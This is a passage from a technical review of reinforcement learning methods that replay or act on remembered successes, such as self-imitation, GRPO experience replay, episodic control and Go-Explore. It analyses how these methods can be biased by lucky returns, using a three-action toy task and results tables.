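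Storing only the best episodes makes lucky returns harder to remove. A Gamble win stays in a list of the highest returns until a higher return replaces it, and no return in the three-action task exceeds 10. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that most methods of this type need a deterministic environment to guarantee improvement. Their method did well on a walking task when they added random noise to the agent's observations, but noisy observations are a different problem from rewards that depend on chance.

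Keeping only the best episodes can also make the apple trap worse, because the buffer fills with routes to the apples. *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that instead keeps the best known path to each of many different states. The agent usually picks a rarely visited state early in training and a high-scoring one later. It receives the whole stored path to that state as input, earns a small reward for each part it follows, and explores at random from the end.

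In a maze with two apples worth 1 each and distant gold worth 10, PPO with ordinary self-imitation collected only the apples and scored 2. PPO with an exploration bonus sometimes reached the gold and scored about 8.5, but it averaged only 4 because it did not learn to repeat its best episodes. The agent with diverse paths learned to score about 8.5.

The same method scored 22,616 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 12,338 for PPO with an exploration bonus. Both agents trained for 3.2 billion frames and used the character's exact location, read from the game's memory. Ordinary self-imitation scored 2,500 after 0.2 billion frames without location data, so its lower score is weak evidence about how the two ways of storing episodes compare.

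Unlike methods that rely on reset access, this agent has to find its own way back to a stored state. Repeating the stored actions failed when starting positions or movements varied. The trained policy could adapt to such variation, but Guo and colleagues left out the case of random rewards.

### Buffers of successful programs

Writing computer programs seems well suited to self-imitation, because a program that passes a fixed set of tests once will pass them again. In *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to write programs in a language with only eight commands. The algorithm keeps a list of the 10 best programs found so far, trains the network to make them more likely, samples new programs from the network and updates the list.

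They ran each method 25 times on each of 26 tasks. The table gives the average number of successful runs per task.

| Method | Passed the training tests | Also passed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Policy gradient | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Training on the 10 best programs | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The last method was the best on both measures, but more than half of its successful runs failed the held-out tests. On a task that required removing a particular character, 18 of the 25 runs passed the training tests, but none passed the held-out tests.

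Abolafia and colleagues tried changing the tests each time, which might prevent this, on only one task, reversing a list. They found solutions only with fixed tests. They do not explain why, but random tests create the Gamble problem, where a poor program can take a place in the top 10 because it happened to get easy tests.

A program can also reach the right answer through the wrong computation. *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing* (Liang, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of answering "what is two times two" by computing 2 + 2. Training equally on every successful program would reinforce this one as much as a correct one.

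Their method weights each stored program by its probability under the current policy. Let B be the buffer and π(B) the total probability that the policy gives to the programs in it. Then

expected reward = π(B) × (average reward inside B) + (1 − π(B)) × (average reward outside B)

Both averages use the policy's own probabilities, so they split the original objective exactly. The buffer therefore reduces the variance of the updates without changing the objective. This weighting is another form of the importance weighting that corrects prioritized replay.

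Early in training, the policy gives successful programs almost no probability. If π(B) is 0.001, the exact weights give the buffer almost no influence on the update. Liang and colleagues therefore set a minimum weight for the buffer, which introduces some bias until π(B) exceeds the minimum. On a benchmark of questions about data tables, their system answered 46.3% correctly, compared with 43.7% for the best earlier system.

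The method assumes that running a program again will give the same reward. If it had stored a single win for Gamble, it would multiply the probability of choosing Gamble by that win's reward of 10 instead of by Gamble's mean reward of 1. Weighting by the policy's probabilities corrects for how often the agent chooses an action, but not for how often the environment rewards it.

### Replaying correct answers in language models

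Reinforcement learning is now used to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common method, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The mean replaces V. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. GRPO normally uses these answers for one round of training and then discards them, including the rare correct one.

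In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) saved a trained model's correct answers for a second training run. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model in the usual way, had it write 64 answers per question and kept the correct ones. They then restarted from the original model and added two stored answers to each group of 16 new ones. If all 16 new answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO alone. With the two stored answers in the group, the correct answers have an advantage of 2.83 and the wrong ones −0.35.

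The table compares the results on three sets of mathematics competition problems.

| Problems | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 77.0% | 82.2% |

The AIME figures are the highest points on each training curve. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is about half a problem. Replay also sped up the second run, which matched the earlier best score on AIME 2024 after 135 steps instead of 380. The 135 steps don't include the first run, which produced the stored answers.

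Zhang and colleagues also tried replaying wrong answers and found no measurable benefit. They suggest that mistakes vary too much between models and stages of training for old ones to be useful. This explanation may not apply to a crash that an agent can reach in only a few ways.

A stored answer to a mathematics problem will get the same mark every time, so its reward is not due to luck as a Gamble win is. However, the model may have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which won't help it with other problems. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ExGRPO* that replaying such answers made the errors spread. One model began putting invalid code into its solutions to mathematics problems, and they traced this to stored answers.

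Their method tries to avoid this through its choice of questions and answers. It favours questions that the model currently gets right about half the time. For each, it replays the stored answer with the lowest entropy, the one in which the current model is least uncertain about each successive word. Among correct answers, those whose reasoning another language model had judged sound tended to have lower entropy than those whose reasoning it had judged faulty. Replay starts only once the model solves more than 35% of the problems in a batch.

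On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, this raised the average score from 45.3 to 48.3 on mathematics tests and from 56.4 to 58.3 on other reasoning tests. Across five models, the average gains were 3.5 points on the mathematics tests and 7.6 on the others. These averages may overstate the typical gain because they include a Llama model whose training collapsed without replay. Early lucky hits helped that weak model by giving it some successes to learn from. Zhan and colleagues did not use the 35% threshold for that model.

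The model did best when replay made up half of each batch, and at 75% it did worse than with no replay. The method also removes a question from the buffer once the model answers it correctly in every attempt. This saves effort, but Qin and colleagues found that models can later forget problems they have mastered. The buffer doesn't protect against this, though the model may see the removed questions again among the new ones.

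*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* favours stored answers with the largest advantages, whether positive or negative. It therefore replays rare failures on easy problems as well as rare successes on hard ones. Each batch contains all the new answers plus half as many stored ones, none more than 10 training steps old. This limit lets the buffer reuse recent answers but prevents it from acting as a long-term memory.

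The average score on five mathematics tests rose by 0.61 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.60 for one with 1.7 billion and 1.66 for one with 4 billion. The largest gain is uncertain, because the 4-billion-parameter model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.25 between runs. Two simpler versions of the method, which drew the whole batch from a mixed pool of old and new answers, did worse than ordinary GRPO on the largest model.

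*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticises replaying whole answers because only a few decisions in an answer may be critical, and because old answers fit the model less well as it changes. Its method instead reuses individual decisions at those critical points.

### Preventing a loss of variety

Replaying a few early successes can make a model's behaviour too uniform. Qin, Tan and colleagues (*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, 2025) observed this in a language model that could run code to solve mathematics problems. With plain self-imitation, the entropy of its choices collapsed and it stopped exploring before it had learned to use the code tool well.

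Their method, SPEAR, changes the training in four ways:

- Self-imitation starts with a low weight that increases during training, so the model can try different approaches before it settles on one.
- The algorithm compares each old reward with the median of recent group averages. A success worth 1 had an advantage of 0.8 if its group averaged 0.2. Once the median has risen to 0.9, the advantage is only 0.1. The algorithm replays a success only if both its original and its updated advantage are positive.
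- It leaves some words out of the update if the model is already very confident in them and further training would make it more so.
- A separate reward for using tools encourages exploration early on and then fades.

The next table shows success rates in percent on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and mathematics. The middle column shows results with self-imitation but without the reward for tool use.

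| Test and model size | Baseline | With self-imitation | Full SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8 | 77.3 | 88.9 |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8 | 74.2 | 77.5 |
| AIME 2024, 32 billion | 64.7 | 63.8 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2025, 32 billion | 54.0 | 56.9 | 60.1 |

Most of the gain in WebShop comes from self-imitation, while most of the gain in ALFWorld comes from the reward for tool use. On AIME 2024, self-imitation alone slightly lowered the score.

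The updated advantage filters out successes that have become ordinary, but it doesn't filter out lucky ones. If the median in the three-action task is 2, a Gamble win still has an advantage of 8. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* acknowledges this limitation for agents that use unreliable tools, whose high rewards may reflect chance rather than good decisions. It suggests judging individual steps as well as the final result.

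## Acting on the best remembered outcome

Self-imitation changes the policy through repeated network updates, whereas episodic control lets the agent look up its next action in a table of past returns.

In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan proposed that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in remembering particular events, contributes to decisions by supporting a return to the best remembered outcome. Their simulated episodic agent stored a sequence of actions whenever it led to a larger reward than expected. When the agent reached a state on a stored sequence, it followed the sequence that had led to the largest reward. They compared it with an agent that planned ahead using a learned model but made errors because planning is demanding. In random decision trees, the episodic agent did better when both had little experience, and its lead lasted longer in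 trees with more branches. However, its long-run performance was poor and barely improved with more experience. How long it led also depended on the size of the planner's errors, which Lengyel and Dayan set by hand.

### One lookup and one update

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, turned the idea into an algorithm for video games. At the end of each episode, it works backwards through the steps and computes the return R from each. If the table has no entry for that state and action, it stores R. Otherwise it applies

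Q(s, a) ← max(Q(s, a), R)

If the agent has never tried an action in its current state, it averages that action's entries from the k most similar states (k was 11 on Atari). One version used a fixed random projection to reduce each screen to a vector of 64 numbers, and measured similarity by the distance between vectors.

Suppose k is 3 and the agent has tried going left in its current state, with a best return of 12. It has never gone right there, but the entries for going right in the three nearest states are 20, 8 and 5, which average 11. It goes left because 12 is higher than 11, and this time the return is 9. The table keeps the 12 because 9 is lower. A return of 15 would have raised the entry to 15. If a random exploratory move had instead taken the agent right for a return of 4, the table would hold 4 for that action, and the agent would use that value instead of the estimate of 11.

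*Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes acting on the best remembered outcome as a more aggressive version of tabular learning from complete returns. In a deterministic game, this makes sense for the same reason as self-imitation, whereas averaging the returns would lower the first move's estimated value because of later mistakes.

### What a table of maxima loses

When outcomes are random, the same rule overvalues an action after one lucky result. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that an entry can never decrease, which would make the agent strongly risk-seeking in random environments. In the three-action task, the table would look like this after 20 tries of each action.

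| Action | True mean | Entry after 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 2 |
| Gamble | 1 | 10 with probability 0.88, otherwise 0 |
| Hazard | 0.97 | 3, almost certainly |

The probability for Gamble is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. The best action usually now has the lowest entry. Hazard's entry rises to 3 after its first harmless outcome and stays there no matter how many disasters follow.

These disasters can go on for a long time without changing the agent's choice. Suppose the agent tries each action once and receives 2 from Safe, 0 from Gamble and 3 from Hazard. It then chooses the action with the highest entry, which is Hazard, except on 0.5% of steps, when it acts at random (the rate Blundell and colleagues used). On average, it takes 6,000 steps for these random actions to produce a win from Gamble, and by then Hazard has caused about 60 disasters. After the first win the agent switches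 to Gamble, and it never switches back, however often Gamble loses.

A table that stores the highest return seen for each action in each state handles a disaster better when the action always causes it. If stepping off a cliff always gives −200, the stored maximum is also −200, and updates for other states can't change it as they can in a neural network. But an agent that avoids the cliff stops updating that entry, and a full table removes the entry that has gone longest without an update. The agent must then estimate the value of stepping off the cliff from similar states, where the same move may have been harmless.

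Taking the maximum causes less bias when states rarely repeat. If Gamble has been tried once in each of the 11 nearest states, the expected average of their entries is 1, but after 20 tries in each, it is about 8.8. In the Atari experiments, 10% to 60% of state-action pairs had exact matches in the table, depending on the game, compared with fewer than 0.1% in three-dimensional mazes.

### Neural episodic control

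*Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) replaced both the fixed measure of similarity and the maximum. A neural network converts each screen into a key. It is trained to make the value estimates more accurate, so it can learn to ignore details that don't affect the return. For each action, the agent averages the values stored with the 50 nearest keys, giving more weight to closer ones.

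The stored value combines the next 100 rewards with an estimate of later rewards. If the same key is already in memory, the algorithm moves its value part of the way towards the new one, as in Q-learning, so an entry can fall as well as rise. Pritzel and colleagues found that this step size could be large, which lets the agent learn quickly but makes each entry depend mostly on recent outcomes. With a step size of 0.5, a disaster would lower Hazard's entry from 3 to −98.5, and seven harmless tries would bring it back above 2.

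Averaging over neighbours can also miss rare disasters. If the 50 nearest entries for Hazard each record one independent outcome, there is a 61% chance that none records a disaster.

The method avoids one distortion because it doesn't need to clip rewards to between −1 and 1. In *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Alien*, a special item lets the player attack enemies for large rewards. Agents trained on clipped rewards largely ignored it, while the new agent actively used it.

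### How long the early lead lasts

Pritzel and colleagues compared several methods on 57 Atari games. The table gives median scores as a percentage of the gap between random and human play.

| Frames of play | DQN | Prioritized replay | Table of maxima | Neural episodic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.7 | −2.4 | 12.8 | 16.7 |
| 4 million | 2.4 | 2.7 | 26.6 | 36.0 |
| 10 million | 15.7 | 22.4 | 45.4 | 54.6 |
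| 20 million | 26.8 | 38.6 | 55.9 | 72.0 |
| 40 million | 52.7 | 89.0 | 61.9 | 83.3 |

Both episodic methods started far ahead, but at 40 million frames, or about 185 hours of play, prioritized replay had the highest median score. Its lead over neural episodic control was much larger in the mean score, at 332% to 145%. Ordinary DQN also had a slightly higher mean than neural episodic control, at 151%.

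Blundell and colleagues saw a similar pattern on five Atari games. Their table learned faster than the other methods at first on all five, but some network-based agents eventually overtook it on *Q\*bert* and *River Raid*. They suggest that as episodes get longer, each one adds relatively little new experience, while a network can apply what it has learned more widely.

The table-based agent kept its advantage for longer when rewards were sparse. In one maze, the agent had to follow coloured signs to the only apple and avoid three lemons. The table-based agent needed 20 to 30 million frames to achieve a positive average reward, and A3C never achieved one. Blundell and colleagues attribute this to A3C's weak response to the few successes it found by chance.

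### Training a network from the table

Later hybrids use the table as a teacher. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks*, trained a DQN towards two targets at once, by minimizing

(Q − S)² + λ(Q − H)²

Here S is the usual Q-learning target and H is the highest return in the table for that state and action. If the table has no exact match, the algorithm omits the second term. The network alone chooses the actions.

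In the three-action task, S is the reward and Q settles at (mean reward + λH)/(1 + λ), ignoring the clipping that Lin and colleagues used. With λ = 0.1, the value they used, Gamble's estimate is 1.82 once the table holds a win, which is still below Safe's 2. Above λ = 0.125, Gamble's estimate is higher than Safe's. A hybrid can therefore limit the bias of stored maxima, but only if the table's influence is small enough.

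After 40 million frames, the hybrid had a median score of 92.8% on the 57 games, compared with 79.1% for DQN after 200 million. Exceptional scores in games where states often repeat, such as *Video Pinball* and *Atlantis*, contributed much to its mean of 528%. Lin and colleagues' comparison did not include prioritized replay, which had a median of 89.0% in the earlier experiments. The hybrid's advantage over the best alternative therefore seems much smaller than its advantage over DQN.

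Lin and colleagues also trained agents for 200 million frames on four games, where the hybrid kept its lead over DQN and over a version trained on ordinary returns instead of maxima. This suggests that a hybrid can keep its early advantage, but each agent had only one run per game. They left random environments to future work.

Liang, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning with Expanded State-reward Space*, use the memory differently, giving the network similar past states as extra input and adding the returns that followed them to the current reward. They report that this method outperformed the ones they compared it with on simulated control tasks and reduced overestimation.

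### Remedies for overestimation

Stored returns can reduce overestimation as well as cause it. Q-learning takes the maximum over uncertain estimates, which can push its values far above any return the agent has achieved. In two games where this happened to DQN, Lin and colleagues' hybrid stayed stable because the stored returns pulled its estimates back down. *Solving Continuous Control with Episodic Memory* (Kuznetsov and Filchenkov, 2021) found that in two simulated walking tasks, the stored returns, which came from older, worse policies, were always lower than the network's estimates.

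*Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2021) addresses the bias from taking a maximum over noisy estimates. Suppose two plans are both worth 0 and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate averages 0.5. The paper's algorithm uses one network to choose the better plan and another to estimate its value. If the two networks' errors are independent, the second network's estimate averages 0.

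The algorithm plans using stored episodes. At each step, it compares the return the agent received with a network's estimate from similar experience, and passes the higher one back to the previous step. Without a second network, the algorithm severely overestimated returns and performed worse, especially in a task where a simulated humanoid had to avoid falling.

A second network can't correct for a lucky return, because both networks train on it. Suppose a corridor with no rewards or choices leads to Gamble, and there is no discounting. One step before Gamble, a win gives a target of 10, but after a loss the algorithm replaces the return of 0 with Gamble's estimated value of 1. The average target is

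0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

One step earlier, the estimate is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, so the corridor to Gamble looks better than a corridor to Safe. Hu and colleagues also penalize overestimates more than underestimates, which would offset some of this bias.

They proved that a tabular version of their algorithm finds the optimal values in deterministic environments. They also showed that the learned policy falls short of the optimal value by at most 2μ/(1 − γ) if luck can raise a return above an action's true value by at most μ. In Gamble, μ is 9, so this bound is at least 18, while the actions' mean returns differ by only about 1.

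Averaging reduces the effect of luck more directly. The agent in *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021) writes each new value into several memory slots as a weighted average and refines the stored values later. The paper reports faster and better learning than strong alternatives, including in random environments. But averaging also preserves the effects of old mistakes. Blundell and colleagues tried storing each new return instead of the maximum, and this did worse in preliminary tests. An agent can't tell from a low return alone whether it had bad luck, which it should count, or played poorly in a way it has since corrected, which it should ignore.

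### When forgetting helps

Deleting old entries is another way to remove the effects of earlier, worse play. Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards (2022) tested this in *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories*, using four 20 × 20 grids where an agent had to find a single reward from random starting positions. They limited how many states the table could hold and replaced the oldest entries first.

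The agent generally did slightly better when its memory could hold 60% to 70% of the states than when it could hold all of them. It chose actions using the nearest remembered state, which made its directions more consistent across neighbouring squares and its paths shorter. The benefit appeared only when nearby squares had similar codes in memory. With unrelated codes, any memory limit made the agent worse. Deleting random entries also removed the benefit, and a memory that could hold only 25% of the states hurt performance in every grid except the one without obstacles.

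This table kept the latest return for each action, so these results don't show that forgetting corrects the bias of stored maxima. In a table of maxima, deleting the oldest entries would not remove Gamble's lucky 10, because an agent that keeps choosing Gamble keeps that entry recent. The rule also deleted rarely visited squares at the edges more often than random deletion did. That helped in a task with one goal and no disasters, but in a task with disasters, a rarely visited square could be next to a cliff.

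### Remembering failures instead

Two papers from 2025 extend episodic control. *Agentic Episodic Control* uses a language model to add meaning to the agent's description of each state. For environments where some situations are rare, *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* combines episodic memory with a recurrent network that keeps track of recent observations.

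*Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026) uses remembered failures to choose actions, rather than the usual successes. The memory stores the last steps of episodes that ended in a fall or collision. At each step, the agent proposes 5 or 10 actions and retrieves failures from similar states, keeping those with the lowest returns. It scores each proposed action by its distance from the actions that preceded those failures, minus a penalty for predicted risk, and takes the action with the highest score.

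Miao tested the method on four simulated walking tasks with five seeds each. Adding it to SAC raised the best average return on all four, for example from 4,103 to 4,729 on one two-legged task and from 3,278 to 3,404 on a hopping task. Kuznetsov and Filchenkov's method, which uses stored returns, did worse than plain SAC on three of the four tasks.

The failure memory also helped agents stay upright early in training. On a humanoid task, agents trained with CrossQ, a more recent algorithm, lasted an average of 829 steps out of a possible 1,000 with the memory and 431 without it, measured between 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. Miao did not test whether the agents kept avoiding old failures after falls had become rare.

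Remembering the worst outcomes has the opposite bias to remembering the best. When the memory treated too many states as similar, the hopping agent became too cautious and its best return fell substantially. Because the memory doesn't store attempts that ended harmlessly, it could lead the agent to avoid Hazard even if Hazard were the best action, as replaying disasters too often could.

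## Returning to stored states in the environment

An agent with a memory like Miao's can return to a remembered state and retry an action to find out how often it ends harmlessly. After one disaster in 100 tries of Hazard, the 95% interval for its value ran from about −8 to 2.9. If the agent returns for 10,000 new tries and meets 100 disasters, the interval narrows to about 0.5 to 1.4, entirely below Safe's value of 2.

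When an agent returns to a state many times, it trains on that state more, but the environment still determines what happens next. The outcomes therefore keep their true frequencies, but only if the algorithm keeps the bad ones as well as the good ones. If the algorithm restores a saved simulator state, it also has to reseed the random number generator, or the same action may repeat the same outcome.

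An agent can restore a stored state directly if it is able to reset the environment to that state. Otherwise, it needs a route it can follow reliably, and each trip uses environment steps.

### Working backwards from a success

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used resets to learn from one recorded game:

1. The algorithm starts each episode from a saved state near the end of the recording.
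2. The agent plays on from there and learns from the rewards it receives, using PPO. It does not copy the recorded actions.
3. Once at least 20% of episodes equal or beat the recording's score from that point, the algorithm moves the start a little earlier.
4. Training ends when the start has moved back to the beginning of the game.

At each stage the agent has to learn only a short stretch, because it can already play most of what follows. Salimans and Chen measured how much this shortens learning on Schaul and colleagues' task of choosing the right action N times in a row. The agent works backwards and learns one action at a time, so the total number of steps grows with N² instead of 2ᴺ. For N = 20, N² is 400 and 2ᴺ is about a million.

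In *Montezuma's Revenge*, random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. The recording scored 71,500 points, and the trained agent scored 74,500 by collecting extra diamonds. Training took 50 billion frames on 128 GPUs, which was too much to repeat the run and check the method's consistency. The policy was also fragile. When the game repeated the previous action with probability 0.25 ("sticky actions"), the average score fell to about 10,000. The method worked much less well on *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*.

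The procedure would stall if the demonstration recorded a lucky outcome, such as a Gamble win in the three-action task. The agent learns from its own rewards to choose Safe, which gives a reward of 2 and never matches the recorded 10. Even an agent that always gambled would match it only 10% of the time, which is not often enough for the start to move back.

### How Go-Explore finds its own successes

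Salimans and Chen needed a person to record a good game. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) removed that requirement in *Go-Explore*. They argued that agents explore badly for two reasons. An agent may find a promising area, turn to another and forget how to get back (detachment), or its random exploratory actions may knock it off course on the way there (derailment). If a route needs 100 exact actions and the agent takes a wrong one on 5% of steps, it completes the route only 0.6% of the time.

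Go-Explore deals with detachment by keeping an archive outside the network, and with derailment by not exploring until the agent has arrived. The archive groups similar game screens into cells. On Atari, the first version shrank each screen to an 11 × 8 greyscale image with eight levels of brightness, and screens that then looked identical shared a cell. For each cell, the archive stores the actions that led there, the saved state of the game, the score so far and the length of the route. It begins with the starting state alone and grows as follows:

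1. **Select.** The algorithm picks a cell at random, favouring those it has rarely visited or that recently led somewhere new. No cell's chance ever drops to zero.
2. **Return.** It restores the cell's saved game state.
3. **Explore.** It takes up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction.
4. **Update.** It adds every new cell it reached. If it reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score by a shorter route, it replaces the stored route.

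*TopoExplore* (2026), which adds one term to the selection rule and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone, gives the original rule as a formula. Leaving out the parts that need knowledge of the game's layout, a cell's chance of selection is proportional to

1 + Σ [w (1/(v + ε₁))ᵖ + ε₂]

The sum runs over three counts v: how often the algorithm has chosen the cell, how often it has seen the cell, and how often it has chosen the cell since exploration from there last found a new or better one. The other symbols are constants. A cell becomes less likely to be chosen if exploration from it repeatedly finds no new or better cells, but the 1 keeps its probability of being chosen above zero.

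This phase uses no neural network, so weight updates cannot make it forget. It produces a fixed list of actions, which fails as soon as the game responds differently. A second phase, robustification, therefore adds randomness to the game and trains a network with the backward method of Salimans and Chen, using the archive's best runs as the recordings. On the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, robustification succeeded in only 40% of attempts with a single recording, but in all five attempts with ten recordings at once.

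During training, the network sometimes found a solution kept in the archive and later lost it. The researchers therefore saved a copy of the network about every 13 million frames, tested a sample of the most advanced copies, and retested the best one.

### Results on Atari

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) ran both phases of Go-Explore on 11 games that were hard to explore or that earlier methods had not played at human level. They tested the final networks with sticky actions. Go-Explore beat the best earlier result on ten of the games and tied on *Freeway*, where both reached the maximum score. The table gives average scores for five of the games.

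| Game | Average human | Best earlier method | Trained network | Runs found by exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 7,588 | 13,385 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 43,791 | 24,758 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,954 | 6,945 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 95,756 | 60,529 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 2,281 | 3,074 |

The self-imitation agent of Oh and colleagues scored 0 on *Venture* because it had no success to imitate. Go-Explore selects cells largely by how new they are, so it can make progress before it has seen any reward. Go-Explore's training used about 30 billion frames, similar to other large systems of the time but far more than the 50 million steps Oh and colleagues used.

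The network often outscored the runs it learned from, partly because it could learn from the best of ten runs. It scored lower than those runs in *Gravitar* and *Venture*, perhaps because some of them depended on the game being deterministic.

Cells built from the character's position, room and keys gave much higher scores of 1.7 million in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 102,571 in *Pitfall*. A simulated robot arm learned to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door, in 99% of trials. PPO alone earned no reward on that task in a billion frames.

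An archive that keeps the highest-scoring routes keeps them even when the score comes from a bug. In the 2019 experiments, 57 of 100 exploration runs solved the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and in 51 of those the best-scoring route exploited a bug that lets the player stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training the network.

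### The dispute over resets

Uber announced Go-Explore in November 2018, reporting a score of more than 35,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* without game-specific knowledge, over three times the previous record. Irpan (2018) objected in a blog post the same day. The earlier record came from an agent tested with sticky actions, while Go-Explore had faced only a random delay at the start of the game. More importantly, Go-Explore could restore any state during training, and competing methods could not. Irpan cited other work in which a wider choice of starting states had improved results more than almost any change of algorithm.

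Irpan also doubted that one can always solve a predictable version of a task first and make the solution robust later. For example, an archery task might have a tiny target worth 100 points and a large one worth 50. The best policy aims at the tiny target when there is no wind, but at the large one in strong, unpredictable wind. The second phase would still train the agent on recordings of shots at the tiny target.

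Ecoffet and colleagues settled the first objection in their 2019 paper by training and testing the final network with sticky actions, and it still scored 43,763. On resets, they argued that a predictable, resettable simulator is acceptable when only the finished policy has to cope with randomness, as when engineers train a robot in simulation. They distinguished this from problems where no simulator exists and the agent has to cope with randomness throughout, and limited their claims to the first kind. This is a reasonable answer about what the method is for, but the comparison with agents that had no reset access is still uneven.

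The archery objection is harder to answer. As with the lucky recording, the exploration phase stores the best score each route ever reached, but not how often the route would work. The Atari results suggest that this rarely mattered in those games, where randomness came from small slips in control.

### Finding the way back without resets

The 2021 paper also introduced a version that never restores a saved state. It trains a network to travel to a chosen cell, using PPO together with self-imitation. Distant cells are hard to reach directly, so the network receives the cells along the best known route as intermediate goals. After arriving, the agent either acts at random or uses the same network to head for another cell. By the end of training, the network was finding over four times as many new cells as random actions did. The agent copes with randomness from the start, so it needs no second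 phase.

This version averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 on *Pitfall* over ten runs, well above earlier methods and the average human. Go-Explore therefore does not depend on resets to do well, although the version with resets scored far higher, at 1.7 million and 102,571. The version without resets also used the cells built from position, room and keys, but that knowledge alone does not explain the result, since an agent with an ordinary novelty bonus and the same information scored only 12,240 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ecoffet and colleagues did not test random rewards, so there is no evidence on how this version would handle something like Gamble.

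Hand-made cells may not be essential either. *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (2022) instead uses a learned representation to select which states to return to. In experiments that measured exploration without rewards, it reports better exploration than Go-Explore in a maze, a robot-arm task, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*.

### Retrying old states with the current policy

Go-Explore returns to stored states to find new ones, but an agent can also return to a state to check whether it would now do better. *Lucid dreaming for experience replay* (Du, Warnell and colleagues, 2021) adds this check to a version of A3C with self-imitation. One process picks a random state from the replay buffer, resets the game to it and lets the current policy play until the character loses a life or the game ends. If this attempt earns a higher return than the stored one, the algorithm learns from it immediately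 and saves it in a second buffer. Self-imitation then draws from both buffers.

They trained each agent for 50 million steps, including those spent on retries, and ran eight trials per game. The table gives average scores from the best saved network of each trial.

| Game | Without retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 3,559 | 5,065 |
| Freeway | 23.1 | 31.6 |
| Gopher | 4,291 | 6,619 |
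| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.25 | 988 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,975 | 8,532 |
| Name This Game | 6,787 | 8,333 |

The gains are large, and they do not come from extra data, because retries count towards the total. However, the reported statistical certainty is too high because the tests treat 800 game episodes per method as independent when they come from only eight trained agents. The baseline was also weak on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where Oh and colleagues' self-imitation had already scored at least 1,100 without resets.

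Throughout training, about 40% of retries in *Ms. Pac-Man* beat the stored return. Saving every retry, including the worse ones, lowered scores in four of the six games. Storing everything in one buffer twice the size did significantly worse in all six, so the extra memory does not explain the benefit.

Saving only improvements helped in these games, but it loses the main advantage of fresh outcomes. If the agent retries Gamble ten times under this rule, the second buffer will contain wins and no losses. A disaster during a retry never enters the second buffer either. The retries then add to the bias of self-imitation when they could have corrected it.

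### Repeating the actions of a record episode

Most physical robots can't be reset to a stored state, but they can repeat a sequence of movements. *Repetition as Reinforcement* (Yamani, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposed Instant Episode Repetition. Whenever an episode earns a higher total reward than any before it, the agent repeats that episode's sequence of actions in the next few episodes instead of following its policy. Each repeat begins from a slightly different starting state, so it produces new data near the successful run. The agent stores all of this data in the ordinary replay buffer.

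Each repeat counts whether it goes well or badly, unlike a retry that counts only if it improves on the past. Suppose a Gamble win sets the record at 10 and the agent repeats Gamble three times. There is a 73% chance that it loses all three. The four outcomes then average 2.5, which is still above Safe's 2 but much closer to Gamble's true value of 1 than the original 10 was.

The researchers added repetition to SAC and TD3 on eight simulated control tasks, with five seeds each. Repetition improved SAC on six tasks and made little difference on the other two, and it improved TD3 on six. It also helped on a real gripper that had to shift a cube sideways without dropping it, though the gains were again smaller for TD3.

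Every number of repeats from 0 to 7 was tested, and three worked best, raising the area under the learning curve by 10.66% on average across the tasks and both algorithms. The same tasks were used to choose this number and to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be smaller on a new task. The best number also varied by task, from one repeat on a four-legged walking task to five on two others.

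The area under the curve mostly reflects how fast agents learn, and the experiments did not test whether agents retained rare successes. Repeating a fixed sequence of actions works only if a small change in the starting state doesn't make it fail. On a task like *Montezuma's Revenge*, where one mistimed jump is fatal, most repeats would probably fail.

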